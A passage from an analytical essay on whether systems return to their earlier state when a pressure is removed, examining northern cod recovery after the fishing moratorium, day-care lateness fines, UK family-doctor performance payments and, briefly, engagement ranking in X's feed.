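| 2023 | 291 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 338 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2025 | 449 | 1.89 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | – | – |

With natural mortality at 0.47 and fishing mortality at 0.05, 59.5 per cent of the older cod survive each year. Ending fishing would raise that to only 62.5 per cent. If natural mortality fell to its 2025 level of 0.26 and fishing mortality stayed the same, 73 per cent would survive. Further cuts in fishing after 2004 could therefore have done little for the stock, and an explanation of the stall has to account for deaths from other causes.

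Some of those deaths may be unrecorded catches, which can appear as natural mortality in a model's estimates. The recreational fishery is an obvious possible source because the department does not directly measure its catch. That catch, estimated from tagged fish, was about 1,900 tonnes a year between 2006 and 2019, less than 1 per cent of the 2022 biomass. Even a catch several times larger could not explain the death of a third of the older cod every year.

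### Could small numbers keep a stock small?

In standard fisheries theory, a depleted stock grows fastest relative to its size, because each remaining fish has more food and space. An Allee effect is the opposite pattern, in which the stock's growth rate per fish falls as the stock shrinks. Fish in a small stock may breed less successfully, for example, or predators may take a larger share of them.

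An Allee effect can create two fishing thresholds, one for collapse and a lower one for recovery. Suppose a stock can grow by 20 per cent a year at medium numbers but by only 5 per cent when it is very small. The stock collapses if fishing removes more than 20 per cent a year, and then grows again only if fishing removes less than 5 per cent. If the small stock shrinks even without fishing, the recovery threshold is below zero and a moratorium cannot restore the stock.

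Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, looked for this pattern in the cod off Newfoundland's south coast, a separate stock. One of their models relates the number of young fish, R, to the spawning biomass, S:

R = R<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (S<sub>50</sub>/S)^c)

R<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of young the stock can produce, and S<sub>50</sub> is the spawner biomass that produces half of it. As the stock shrinks, the number of young per unit of spawner biomass keeps rising if c is 1 but eventually falls if c is above 1. Suppose R<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and S<sub>50</sub> is 100. At a biomass of 100, each unit produces 5 young whatever the value of c. At a biomass of 20, each unit produces 8.3 young if c is 1 but only 1.9 if c is 2.

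Using data from 1959 to 2017, Perälä and colleagues found that c was almost certainly above 1. They used two models, which gave thresholds for the Allee effect of about 86,000 and 90,000 tonnes, roughly 45 per cent of the largest biomass on record. The threshold is less certain than the existence of the effect, because the estimates dropped to between 61,000 and 66,000 tonnes when the researchers halved the upper limits they had set on the models' parameters.

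The models also contain no measure of temperature or food. If the ocean was less favourable when the stock was small, that could produce the same curve. The south coast stock has been in the critical zone since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, but its history is a poor test of whether it can recover without fishing, because the government closed the fishery for only three years, from 1994 to 1996. Canadian catches then quickly returned to 1980s levels.

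Northern cod show no such Allee effect. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, reports that the number of young per spawner did not clearly fall even at the lowest biomass on record. Regular, who leads the department's assessment of the stock, thinks the effect probably begins at a lower biomass than the stock has ever reached. Since 2015 the stock has produced about 80 per cent as many young a year as it did before the collapse, which makes it unlikely that the population is too small to breed well.

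A small stock can also suffer if each fish is more likely to be eaten. In the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, cod deaths from causes other than fishing more than tripled in two decades. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* examines whether such an increase could stop a stock from growing. Some people suspect that harp seals have kept northern cod from recovering in this way. Regular found no evidence of this, since the seals mainly affect young cod and their apparent impact has dwindled. But Jake Rice, a former chief scientist of the department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW in 2025 that the evidence was not strong enough to rule out either seals or a shortage of prey as a major factor.

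Heavy fishing might also have changed the stock genetically. Northern cod now mature much earlier than they used to, and if fishing had selected for early maturity, the change could persist long after fishing stopped. A 2021 genome study found little genetic change despite decades of fishing, and Regular infers from this that the shift in maturity is reversible.

### Cold water and scarce capelin

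Capelin, a small schooling fish and the main prey of northern cod, collapsed in 1991, the year before the moratorium, during a spell of extreme cold. They have not returned to their earlier numbers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most of the natural mortality of cod since 2010 to the availability of capelin. If this is right, the government removed one pressure, fishing, while another, the shortage of capelin, remained. A plot of cod abundance against fishing alone would then appear to show hysteresis, much as nitrogen may have exaggerated the hysteresis in Lake Veluwe.

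The timing since 2004 supports this account. Fishing mortality barely changed, yet the cod stock grew, stalled and grew again. Capelin and cod both partly recovered up to the mid-2010s. The ocean entered a warm phase around 2020, capelin approached their highest level since the collapse in 2024 and 2025, and cod increased in 2025. This pattern would be expected if the stock follows its food supply. A fold in the response to fishing does not by itself explain why growth stopped and restarted while fishing mortality was nearly constant.

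Longer records suggest that ocean conditions also affected the stock. Northern cod live in the coldest part of their species' range, so unusually cold water is likely to harm them. Memorial University's *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* describes research in which warm phases brought more plankton, the base of the food supply for fish. The researchers' background article, *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, points out that the record catches of the late 1960s, though more than the stock could sustain, followed an exceptionally favourable warm period. Returning to an earlier decade's fishing levels would not restore the ocean conditions of that decade.

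Steele, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and assessing nonlinear drivers of capelin and Atlantic cod population dynamics*, tested 12 possible influences on capelin and cod. Their method assumes that if one quantity drives another, the history of the second should contain enough information to reconstruct the first. They then slightly raised and lowered each apparent driver in a forecasting model. In the model, more capelin led to more cod in every year from 1984 to 2019, and warmer conditions generally helped both species.

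The test also implied that higher catches led to more cod, which cannot be right. Steele and colleagues explain that catches rise and fall with the number of fish available, so an effect can appear as a cause in this test. They accept the result for capelin because other research shows that well-fed cod grow better and that starvation contributed to natural mortality. Their capelin model predicted cod poorly over the whole period and well only when they excluded 1987 to 1991. The case for capelin therefore depends more on the biology than on this test.

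A similar difficulty affects the most direct statistical claim that northern cod have a fold. In *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (2019), Sguotti, Otto and colleagues studied 19 collapsed cod stocks. Two had recovered, six were recovering and 11 remained depleted. They used a model in which sea temperature determines whether the response to fishing is smooth or folded, and concluded that most of the stocks had a fold.

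For northern cod, however, the estimated effect of temperature is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of fishing has the wrong sign, associating heavier fishing with a larger stock. This is probably the same artefact, since fishing was heavy in the years when cod were plentiful. The model fits the northern cod data closely, but that is weak evidence that the stock would follow a folded curve if fishing were reduced.

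A second pressure explains the cod better than a fold does, but it does not explain the capelin, which, as Steele and colleagues acknowledge, stayed unproductive even after the climate returned to average. In *Bottom-Up Regulation of Capelin, a Keystone Forage Species*, Buren, Koen-Alonso and colleagues (2014) found that ocean climate affects capelin through their food supply, and that a regime shift in the early 1990s had a separate effect. Since the collapse, capelin have spawned about three weeks later, so their larvae may miss the peak of the plankton they eat. If late spawning keeps capelin scarce and scarcity keeps them spawning late, capelin could have a fold that cod lack, but researchers have not demonstrated such a loop.

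### How the benchmark moved

From 2010 the limit reference point for northern cod was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock had produced reasonable numbers of young. In 2023 the department extended its model back to 1954, added capelin to it and replaced this limit with 40 per cent of B<sub>MSY</sub>. The new limit was lower, so the stock moved into the cautious zone after more than 30 years in the critical zone. Regular told Sustainable Fisheries UW that "the amount of cod in the water hasn't changed" and that better methods had changed how it was interpreted.

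B<sub>MSY</sub> is an unreliable basis for a benchmark because it depends on how fast fish grow, when they mature, how many die naturally and which sizes the fishery catches, all of which have changed since 1954. Regular calculated that the choice of years over which to average them could change B<sub>MSY</sub> by about a million tonnes, and therefore the limit by about 400,000. The 2026 figures imply a limit of only about 238,000 tonnes. If that is near the bottom of the possible range, a limit near the top would put the 2026 stock back in the critical zone.

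Regular had recommended keeping a limit based on the number of young fish. Across three models with different assumptions about natural mortality, that limit varied by 48,000 tonnes, compared with 260,000 tonnes for the limit based on B<sub>MSY</sub>. The B<sub>MSY</sub> limit has the advantage of also accounting for how long young fish survive and how much they grow.

The limit has continued to fall. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated the stock's biomass at 524,000 tonnes, or 2.0 times the limit, which implies a limit of about 262,000 tonnes. A year later the department lowered its estimate for 2025 by 14 per cent, to 449,000 tonnes, but the stock was still 1.9 times the limit because the limit had fallen too. Against the older limit it would have been 1.7 times. The department acknowledges that the stock's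 perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass justifies.

There is still a reasonable case for the healthy rating. Estimated biomass rose by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2026, and the 2026 stock would be just over twice the limit even if the previous year's limit still applied. Rice argues that changed ocean conditions had made the old rebuilding target unachievable under any fishing policy. A benchmark that reflects present conditions is useful for deciding how many fish a fleet can safely catch next year.

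In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), the conservation group Oceana Canada objects that the department considered the same amount of fish critically depleted only a few years ago. It also puts capelin at about 20 per cent of their level before the collapse. Its claim that the improvement reflects no meaningful increase in cod is too strong, given the rise since 2024. But that rise comes from a model that the department has had trouble stabilising. Its scientists excluded all tagging data from 2020 onwards because they conflicted with the surveys and reported catches, and the scientists do not yet know the reason for the conflict.

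Another objection concerns who sets the upper reference, the line for the healthy zone. Oceans North's *New DFO Definitions Don't Mean Northern Cod Population Is Healthy* (2025) points out that managers set it and can consider industry's needs, whereas scientists alone determine the limit.

The healthy rating is the wrong measure of whether the collapse has reversed. If poor conditions reduce what a stock can sustain, and the benchmark falls with them, the stock can be rated healthy without returning to its earlier state. A murky lake could likewise be rated healthy because it is no murkier than other murky lakes. Biomass is a clearer measure, and the 2026 stock is about half its former size, which Rice puts at more than 1.1 million tonnes.

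### The return of large quotas

The government set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes in 2024 and 38,000 in 2025. In June 2026 it raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes, as announced in the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), and gave the total harvest rate as 12 per cent. That is about 65,000 tonnes a year from the 2026 biomass. The department's projections include a nearly identical scenario of 64,301 tonnes:

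| Yearly removals (tonnes) | Chance of decline by 2029 | Chance of critical zone in 2029 | Chance of healthy zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 (2025 level) | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |

These figures suggest that the risk of a new collapse by 2029 is small if capelin stay near their recent high levels. Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold removals at the 2025 level until the stock had grown for longer, and warned that the recreational fishery may take thousands of uncounted tonnes. In contrast, the fish harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor, described the stock as thriving and the department's forecasts as too pessimistic in *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO's Failure to Predict Stock Status* (2025).

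The larger quotas also make it harder to learn why the stock stayed low. If capelin kept recovering while fishing stayed very light, scientists could see whether the cod returned to their former numbers. If fishing and capelin increase together, another stall in the cod's recovery would have at least two plausible causes.

### How other stocks recovered

The cod of the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, on the other side of Newfoundland, are in much worse condition and have been in the critical zone since 1990. In 2025 their estimated biomass was about 21,700 tonnes, or 30 per cent of the limit, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) in the Northern Gulf* (2026). That percentage was 19 in 2024, but both estimates come from a smoothed survey index, and one year's rise does not establish a recovery.

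The current moratorium on commercial fishing for this stock began only in 2022, so there has been little time to see its effect. In the department's simulations, the spawning biomass had a 4 per cent chance of increasing over four years with no catch, and no chance of reaching the limit. The forecasts are poor because estimated natural mortality is high. They do not show whether the stock's small size or something in the environment causes that mortality. Unrecorded recreational catches may account for part of the estimated mortality.

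Most depleted stocks have better prospects. In *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations*, Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues (2013) analysed 184 cases, from 153 fish and invertebrate stocks worldwide, in which a stock had fallen below half of B<sub>MSY</sub>. They modelled how long each took to return to B<sub>MSY</sub>, allowing for those that had not yet recovered. A stock with a typical history could usually recover within ten years if managers cut fishing quickly and biomass never fell below a fifth of B<sub>MSY</sub>.

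Predicted recovery time depended heavily on how far a stock had declined. For some collapsed cod stocks it was about ten years, with wide uncertainty. For Atlantic halibut off New England, which spent about a century at roughly 1 per cent of B<sub>MSY</sub>, it was decades. Continued fishing mainly made recovery time less predictable. For a stock at 40 per cent of B<sub>MSY</sub>, the median prediction was five years without fishing and eight years with fishing at the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, while the middle half of the predictions widened from 3–10 years to 5–27 years.

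Stocks that had been moderately overfished for more than 50 years recovered faster than those depleted in under 30 years by a similar rate of overfishing. Neubauer told Rutgers, his university at the time, that he had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that fish under long fishing pressure come to mature earlier, which speeds up population growth. Another is that poor environmental conditions partly caused the quicker declines and also slowed the recovery. Only very intense fishing over a long period seemed to reduce a stock's ability to recover, and such cases were rare in the data.

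Northern cod are at the slow end of this range. The 2026 biomass is about 91 per cent of the department's current B<sub>MSY</sub>, so by the standard of Neubauer and colleagues the stock had still not recovered 34 years after the moratorium began, even though the benchmark had been lowered. Long, unpredictable recoveries are common after a deep collapse and can happen without a second stable state. In many other stocks the fishing never stopped. Of the 62 stocks still depleted when Neubauer and colleagues did their analysis, only 23 per cent had fishing rates below the one that gives the largest sustainable catch.

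## Incentives introduced and withdrawn: day-care fines and doctors' bonuses

Fines and bonuses are easier to study than pressures on a fishery, where several change together and managers can rarely remove one while holding the others constant. Fines and bonuses start and stop on known dates, and researchers can often find similar people who never faced them. They also act on people's motives, so they are a closer parallel to trust and civic capacity than phosphorus or trawling is.

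The main theory of how such payments can do harm is motivation crowding out. People often do things because they think it is right, feel they owe it to someone, or take pride in doing them well. According to the theory, adding a payment or penalty can displace these motives, and they may not return after the incentive is removed.

Suppose a doctor's own motivation produces 10 units of effort, and a bonus adds 6 units but displaces 2 of the original 10. Effort rises to 14 while the bonus lasts. When the bonus ends, effort drops to 8 if the displaced motivation stays lost, or to 10 if it recovers. Effort would also return to 10 if the bonus had never displaced any motivation. Effort would therefore have to fall below the original 10, not just below 14, to be evidence of damage. If a payment or penalty displaces more effort than it adds, effort falls while it is still in force. Something like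 this seems to have happened in a group of Israeli day-care centres.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness, and a teacher had to wait with the child of any late parent. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels for every child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

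Ten shekels was worth about $2.70, less than the price of an hour's babysitting. Parents paid it to the owner with their monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and the teacher who stayed behind received nothing extra. The published weekly counts give these averages per centre:

| Weeks | Stage | Late arrivals a week, fined centres | Late arrivals a week, control centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
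| 5–8 | First month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | Rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness grew in all six fined centres and in none of the four control centres. The fined centres ended with between 1.9 and 2.6 times their original number of late arrivals. The increase took about a month. In the first week of the fine, the fined centres averaged only 6.5 late arrivals, though the control centres also had few that week. Over the next three weeks the average rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2. Cancelling the fine made no visible difference. Even at the end, only about one pick-up in nine was late.

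Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals again rose under the fine, most among families who had often been late before it. In the three weeks after the fine ended, lateness was significantly higher than during the fine. This further rise may be smaller than it looks, because the average during the fine includes the early weeks when lateness was still climbing.

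An attempt to reproduce the effect in an online survey failed. Respondents considered either the day-care situation or a decision about how much income to report for tax, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms. The fines made respondents less inclined to break the rule. When the fines ended, their answers returned to their starting point, with very little sign that the fines had displaced social motives. This result makes it doubtful that people generally treat a fine as permission, but it does not overturn the two field studies, because survey respondents only report what they would do and do not spend weeks learning how a real manager reacts to lateness.

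### Why the lateness outlasted the fine

One explanation is that parents learned from the fine what would happen if they were late too often. Gneezy and Rustichini sketch a model with two types of manager, a strict one who can exclude a child and a mild one who can only charge a fine. At first, parents cannot tell which type they face, so they keep their lateness low enough that neither would act. A manager who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild, and cancelling it later does not make her look strict again.

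Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent and that losing the child's place would cost 10,000. If the parent sees a 0.2 per cent chance that one more late arrival will lead to exclusion, the expected cost is 20 shekels, so the parent is better off coming on time. Once the parent puts that chance at zero, coming late brings a net gain of 5 shekels with the 10-shekel fine and 15 without it. On this account, parents would have behaved the same way whether they had kept all their goodwill towards the teacher or never had much.

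The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents may have regarded the teacher's waiting as a favour that they should not abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people feel no guilt about buying as much of a service as they want. This explains why late pickups rose, but not why they stayed high after week 16, when the teacher's waiting was free again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

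Gneezy and Rustichini find some support for the norm account in another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Participants who were promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who heard no mention of a reward. A small payment can evidently change how people see a task. The experiment did not test whether the change lasts after the payment stops.

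Gneezy and Rustichini also mention a feedback effect. If one child is still waiting, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent makes almost no difference to her. Near-universal punctuality and widespread lateness could then both be stable with no fine, and the fine could have moved the six centres from the first state to the second. Of the proposed explanations, only this one involves two stable states under the same pressure. Nobody has measured whether the feedback is strong enough to produce them.

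These accounts have different implications for restoring punctuality. If parents learned that the manager was mild, a believable threat to exclude repeat latecomers should work. If lateness sustains itself, a few weeks of strict enforcement might be enough, after which punctuality would sustain itself. If the fine destroyed a norm, a threat might make parents punctual without restoring their consideration for the teacher. The day-care studies tried none of these remedies, and Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that they cannot refute either the information account or the norm account.

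The follow-up was also very short, lasting four weeks in the first study and three in the second. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that four weeks should have been enough, because parents had needed only two or three to double their lateness. That assumes people regain restraint as fast as they lose it. If restraint instead had a recovery time of one year, four weeks would close about 7 per cent of the gap, or less than one late arrival a week. The average in the fined centres moved between 16.2 and 20.5 during those four weeks, so a recovery that small would have been invisible. Some parents may also have expected the fine to return, since principals told anyone who asked that it had been a trial whose results were being evaluated. The first study is good evidence that behaviour stayed changed for a month after the fine ended, but it cannot distinguish a permanent change from one that would have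 faded within a year or two.

### Paying family doctors by indicator

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework provides a much longer record. Most British family doctors work in small practices that they own and that contract with the National Health Service (NHS). From April 2004 the NHS paid these practices according to indicators of quality, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was below a target. At first, more than 150 indicators determined 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). The indicators were proxies for good care, and the payments gave practices a strong reason to improve their scores.

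The NHS later withdrew the payments in stages. It dropped a few indicators in 2006 and 2011 and 40 more in 2014, and NHS Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* notes that most of the money released in 2014, and the money released in Scotland, went into capitation, a payment for each registered patient. The withdrawals therefore ended the link between income and scores without an equivalent cut in funding, so lost income is unlikely to be the main reason for what followed.

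The first evidence was reassuring, as scores hardly changed after the bonuses ended. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) used records from 644 practices to follow eight indicators that the NHS had dropped from its bonus scheme in 2006 and 2011. The share of patients on lithium whose practice had checked their blood levels rose from 91.1 per cent in the last paid year to 92.5 per cent six years later. The largest fall was 1.2 percentage points, in cholesterol tests for patients with heart disease.

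However, the practices still had a financial reason to do most of this work. For example, the NHS no longer paid them to measure blood pressure in patients with diabetes, but it still paid them to control it, and a patient with no recent reading counted as a failure. Because the pressure continued in another form, the stable scores are poor evidence that good habits had formed.

The 2014 withdrawal was a better test. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) tracked 12 indicators that lost their payments and six that kept them, across 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. All 12 fell in the first year, while the six hardly changed. The largest fall, 62.3 percentage points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive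 thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and cholesterol control in patients with heart disease fell by 10.7.

Scotland abolished the payments while England kept them, so the two countries can be compared. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, followed 16 indicators for three years after the abolition. Twelve were significantly lower than expected after one year, and ten after three. The last column below compares Scotland with England after adjusting for trends before 2016, so it doesn't equal the simple difference between the two scores.

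| Indicator | Scotland, 2013–14 | Scotland, 2018–19 | Estimated effect after three years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 |
| Foot check in diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control, peripheral arterial disease | 85.3% | 69.0% | −18.5 |
| Blood pressure control, hypertension | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes, loosest target | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 |
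| Flu vaccination in diabetes | 78.2% | 69.0% | −2.4 (not significant) |
| Blood-thinning drugs in heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 (not significant) |

Most of the drop in scores came in the first year, but some indicators kept falling. Relative to England, the score for mental health care planning fell a further 4.6 points a year, and the score for blood pressure control in peripheral arterial disease fell 2.7. Three years of data are too few to show where these declines would have stopped, and the pandemic made a longer comparison impossible.

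Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of the framework and drew their main figures from 11 of them. These figures are the median differences, in percentage points, between actual scores and scores projected from earlier trends.

| Type of indicator | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after payments began | 1 year after payments ended | 3 years after payments ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
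| Simple processes, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes, such as diabetic foot checks | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure control | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

The losses are mostly larger than the gains, which at first sight suggests lasting harm. The two halves of the table cover different indicators, but the pattern also holds in 14 groups of indicators with data on both gains and losses. In those groups, the median gain three years after the payments began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9 points.

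Comparing the loss after the payments ended with the gain after they began is misleading, because quality was already improving before 2004, thanks to national guidelines and other programmes, but was stable before the payments ended. Suppose a score is 60 and rising by 3 points a year when the payments begin. Three years later it is 70, only 1 point above the 69 that the old trend would have produced. It continues to rise, levels off at 85, and drops to 81 when the payments end. The loss of 4 points exceeds the gain of 1, yet the score is 21 points higher than when the scheme began. A loss larger than the gain therefore does not show that a score fell below its original level. It also does not show that the score fell below the level it would have reached without the scheme, because nobody can extend the 2004 trend for a decade with any confidence, especially when many scores were already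 approaching 100 per cent.

### Recorded care and delivered care

When Minchin and colleagues published their results, the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, replied that practices might be recording less care without providing less, as Nursing in Practice reported. The pattern in Scotland largely supports this. Indicators based on prescriptions and laboratory results, which computers log automatically, fell little or not at all. The steepest falls were in care plans and foot checks, for which practices were paid when they ticked a box.

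Blood pressure control lies somewhere between. A doctor can enter a reading in the coded field, which counts towards the score, or in the notes, which do not. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, codes readings for 90 of them, and finds 80 below the target. Its score is 80 per cent. If it later codes only 75 readings and the same proportion are below the target, its score falls to about 67 per cent, although no patient's blood pressure has changed. That 13-point drop is about as large as the one for hypertension in Scotland.

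The gains under the scheme had the same weakness. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and clustered at the target. Some of the later decline may have occurred because doctors stopped gaming the readings.

Changes in recording cannot explain all of the declines, though. Thyroid results reach the record automatically, so the fall of 12.1 points in England probably means that practices ordered fewer tests. The fall in cholesterol control probably has a similar cause, because a patient with no test counts as having missed the target. Morales and colleagues conclude that ending the payments slightly worsened the care patients received. They base this on the Scottish indicators that are hardest to manipulate.

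Evidence on patients' health is thinner and covers only the start of the scheme. Emergency hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell for the conditions in the framework relative to other preventable admissions, by 2.7 per cent in the first year and 7.7 per cent in the third. Other programmes were trying to reduce the same admissions, so the framework may not have caused the whole fall. Deaths from the targeted conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

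### Falls below the starting level

The NHS has also reinstated a payment after withdrawing it, which lets researchers see how quickly practices respond to each change. Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, studied checks on people with serious mental illness. The share of patients whose practice had checked their body mass index fell from 66 to 50 per cent when the payment ended in 2014. It stayed at about 48 per cent until the payment returned in 2019, then rose to 57 per cent within a year. The payment for checks on alcohol consumption ended in 2019, and the share of patients checked fell from 54 to 41 per cent.

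Matias and colleagues estimate that ending the payment for body mass index checks reduced them by 14.3 points and restoring it added 10.2, after adjusting for changes in blood pressure checks, which the NHS paid for throughout. The difference is weak evidence of incomplete recovery, because the estimates come from different groups of patients and the figure for the restored payment covers only one year before the pandemic disrupted care. Body mass index checks seem to have depended mainly on whether the NHS was paying for them. They did not recover during the five years without payment, and Matias and colleagues infer that they had never become part of routine practice.

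Crowding out predicts that performance will fall below its original level once the incentive ends, and a few studies have found such a drop. In England, practices received a separate payment for alcohol screening from 2008 to 2015. According to Morales and colleagues, the payment produced no improvement while it lasted, and screening quickly fell below its 2008 level when it ended. Here too, practices have to record what they do, so the drop may partly reflect less recording rather than less screening.

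The US evidence comes mainly from Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider. *Characterization and effectiveness of pay-for-performance in ophthalmology* describes a study of 35 of its outpatient facilities in northern California between 1999 and 2007. After Kaiser stopped rewarding the facilities for screening, screening rates fell by 3.1 per cent a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6 per cent a year for cervical cancer. Kontopantelis and colleagues note that these losses exceeded the gains made under the rewards. This fits crowding out better than the British results do. But screening could also fall below its original level if staff shifted their effort to work that Kaiser still rewarded, or concluded that managers no longer considered screening important.

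Other American results are mixed. *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* describes a trial at 12 medical centres of the Veterans Affairs health system, in which researchers randomly assigned clinics to different kinds of bonus or to none. Bonuses for individual doctors improved blood pressure control, but *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes* reports that the improvement had not lasted when researchers checked 18 months after the bonuses ended. In the same health system's hospitals, however, better care for heart disease and pneumonia persisted for up to three years after incentives ended, according to *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care*.

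The hospitals' incentives were part of a broader effort to improve care, and Morales and colleagues think other parts of such programmes may explain why some gains last. A trial of alcohol screening in five countries supports this. Nine months later, the benefits of training and support remained, but those of a 12-week payment had gone.

The timing of the last measurement also matters. *Long-Term Effects of Financial Incentives for General Practitioners on Quality Indicators* reports that, in a Swiss trial, the share of patients with diabetes who met their blood pressure target kept rising for six months after the payments stopped. It then fell by about 3 per cent over the next six months but remained above its original level. A follow-up that ended at six months would have missed this decline and suggested that the improvement would last without the payments.

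### Continuity and professional motivation

Scores can also omit important outcomes. Neither continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) nor doctors' professional motivation was a target in the studies that tracked these scores. *Financial incentives to improve the quality of primary care in the UK* describes a survey, conducted soon after the framework began, in which family doctors predicted less continuity, neglect of conditions that earned no payment, and damage to their own motivation.

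Some of this seems to have happened, on a modest scale. Ho and colleagues report that patients rated continuity slightly but significantly worse after the framework began. In one study of 19 indicators that never carried a payment, quality was on trend after one year but 1.9 points below trend after three, perhaps because practices concentrated on work that earned money. Practice staff also told interviewers that they gave less attention to patients' own concerns. But a few studies found that paying practices to provide a service to one group of patients, such as advice on stopping smoking, led them to offer it to other patients for whom they received nothing.

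Little is known about what happened to these unmeasured goods after the payments ended. NHS Scotland abolished the framework to reduce bureaucracy and give doctors more time for patients, but continued to collect some of the old indicators. Morales and colleagues had no data on care outside the indicators, though they suggest that the new arrangements may have improved doctors' satisfaction and helped to recruit and retain them. If doctors spent less time on care plans and more on listening to patients, the scores would have fallen while the care they represented improved. It is equally possible that both the scores and the care declined.

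For similar reasons, falling scores do not by themselves show that doctors had lost motivation. A doctor whose sense of duty is intact will still drop work that only the payment made worthwhile. Withdrawing a payment can also change a doctor's view of the work, much as introducing the fine may have changed parents' view of the manager. For example, the NHS stopped paying doctors to vaccinate asthma patients against flu after new evidence cast doubt on the benefits, and a conscientious doctor might then have given the vaccinations a lower priority. Ho and colleagues say the payments may have weakened internal motivation, but their data do not measure it.

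*Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* found that health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose facilities had lost performance payments were less motivated than workers who had never received them. This would be expected if the payments had crowded out other motives. But losing money they were used to receiving could have demoralised the workers even without crowding out, and the two groups may have differed before the payments began.

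## X's feed algorithm: switched on, then switched off

Social media platforms also depend on a proxy because what users value is hard to observe. They rank posts by engagement, such as likes, replies, reposts and time spent reading. Ziv Epstein, who led a study of the social network X (formerly Twitter), says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment on X, political opinions moved when this kind of ranking started but did not move back when it stopped.

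### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others.

The ranking code that Twitter published in early 2023 estimated the probability that a user would like, repost or reply to each post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results to give the post a score. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts and a like as much as half a repost. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's photograph and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 2 per cent chance of liking an infuriating political post and a 1 per cent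 chance of replying to that. On likes and replies alone, the photograph scores 0.077 and the political post 0.28, so the political post ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. The real system had further steps, and X has since rewritten it, but the version released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

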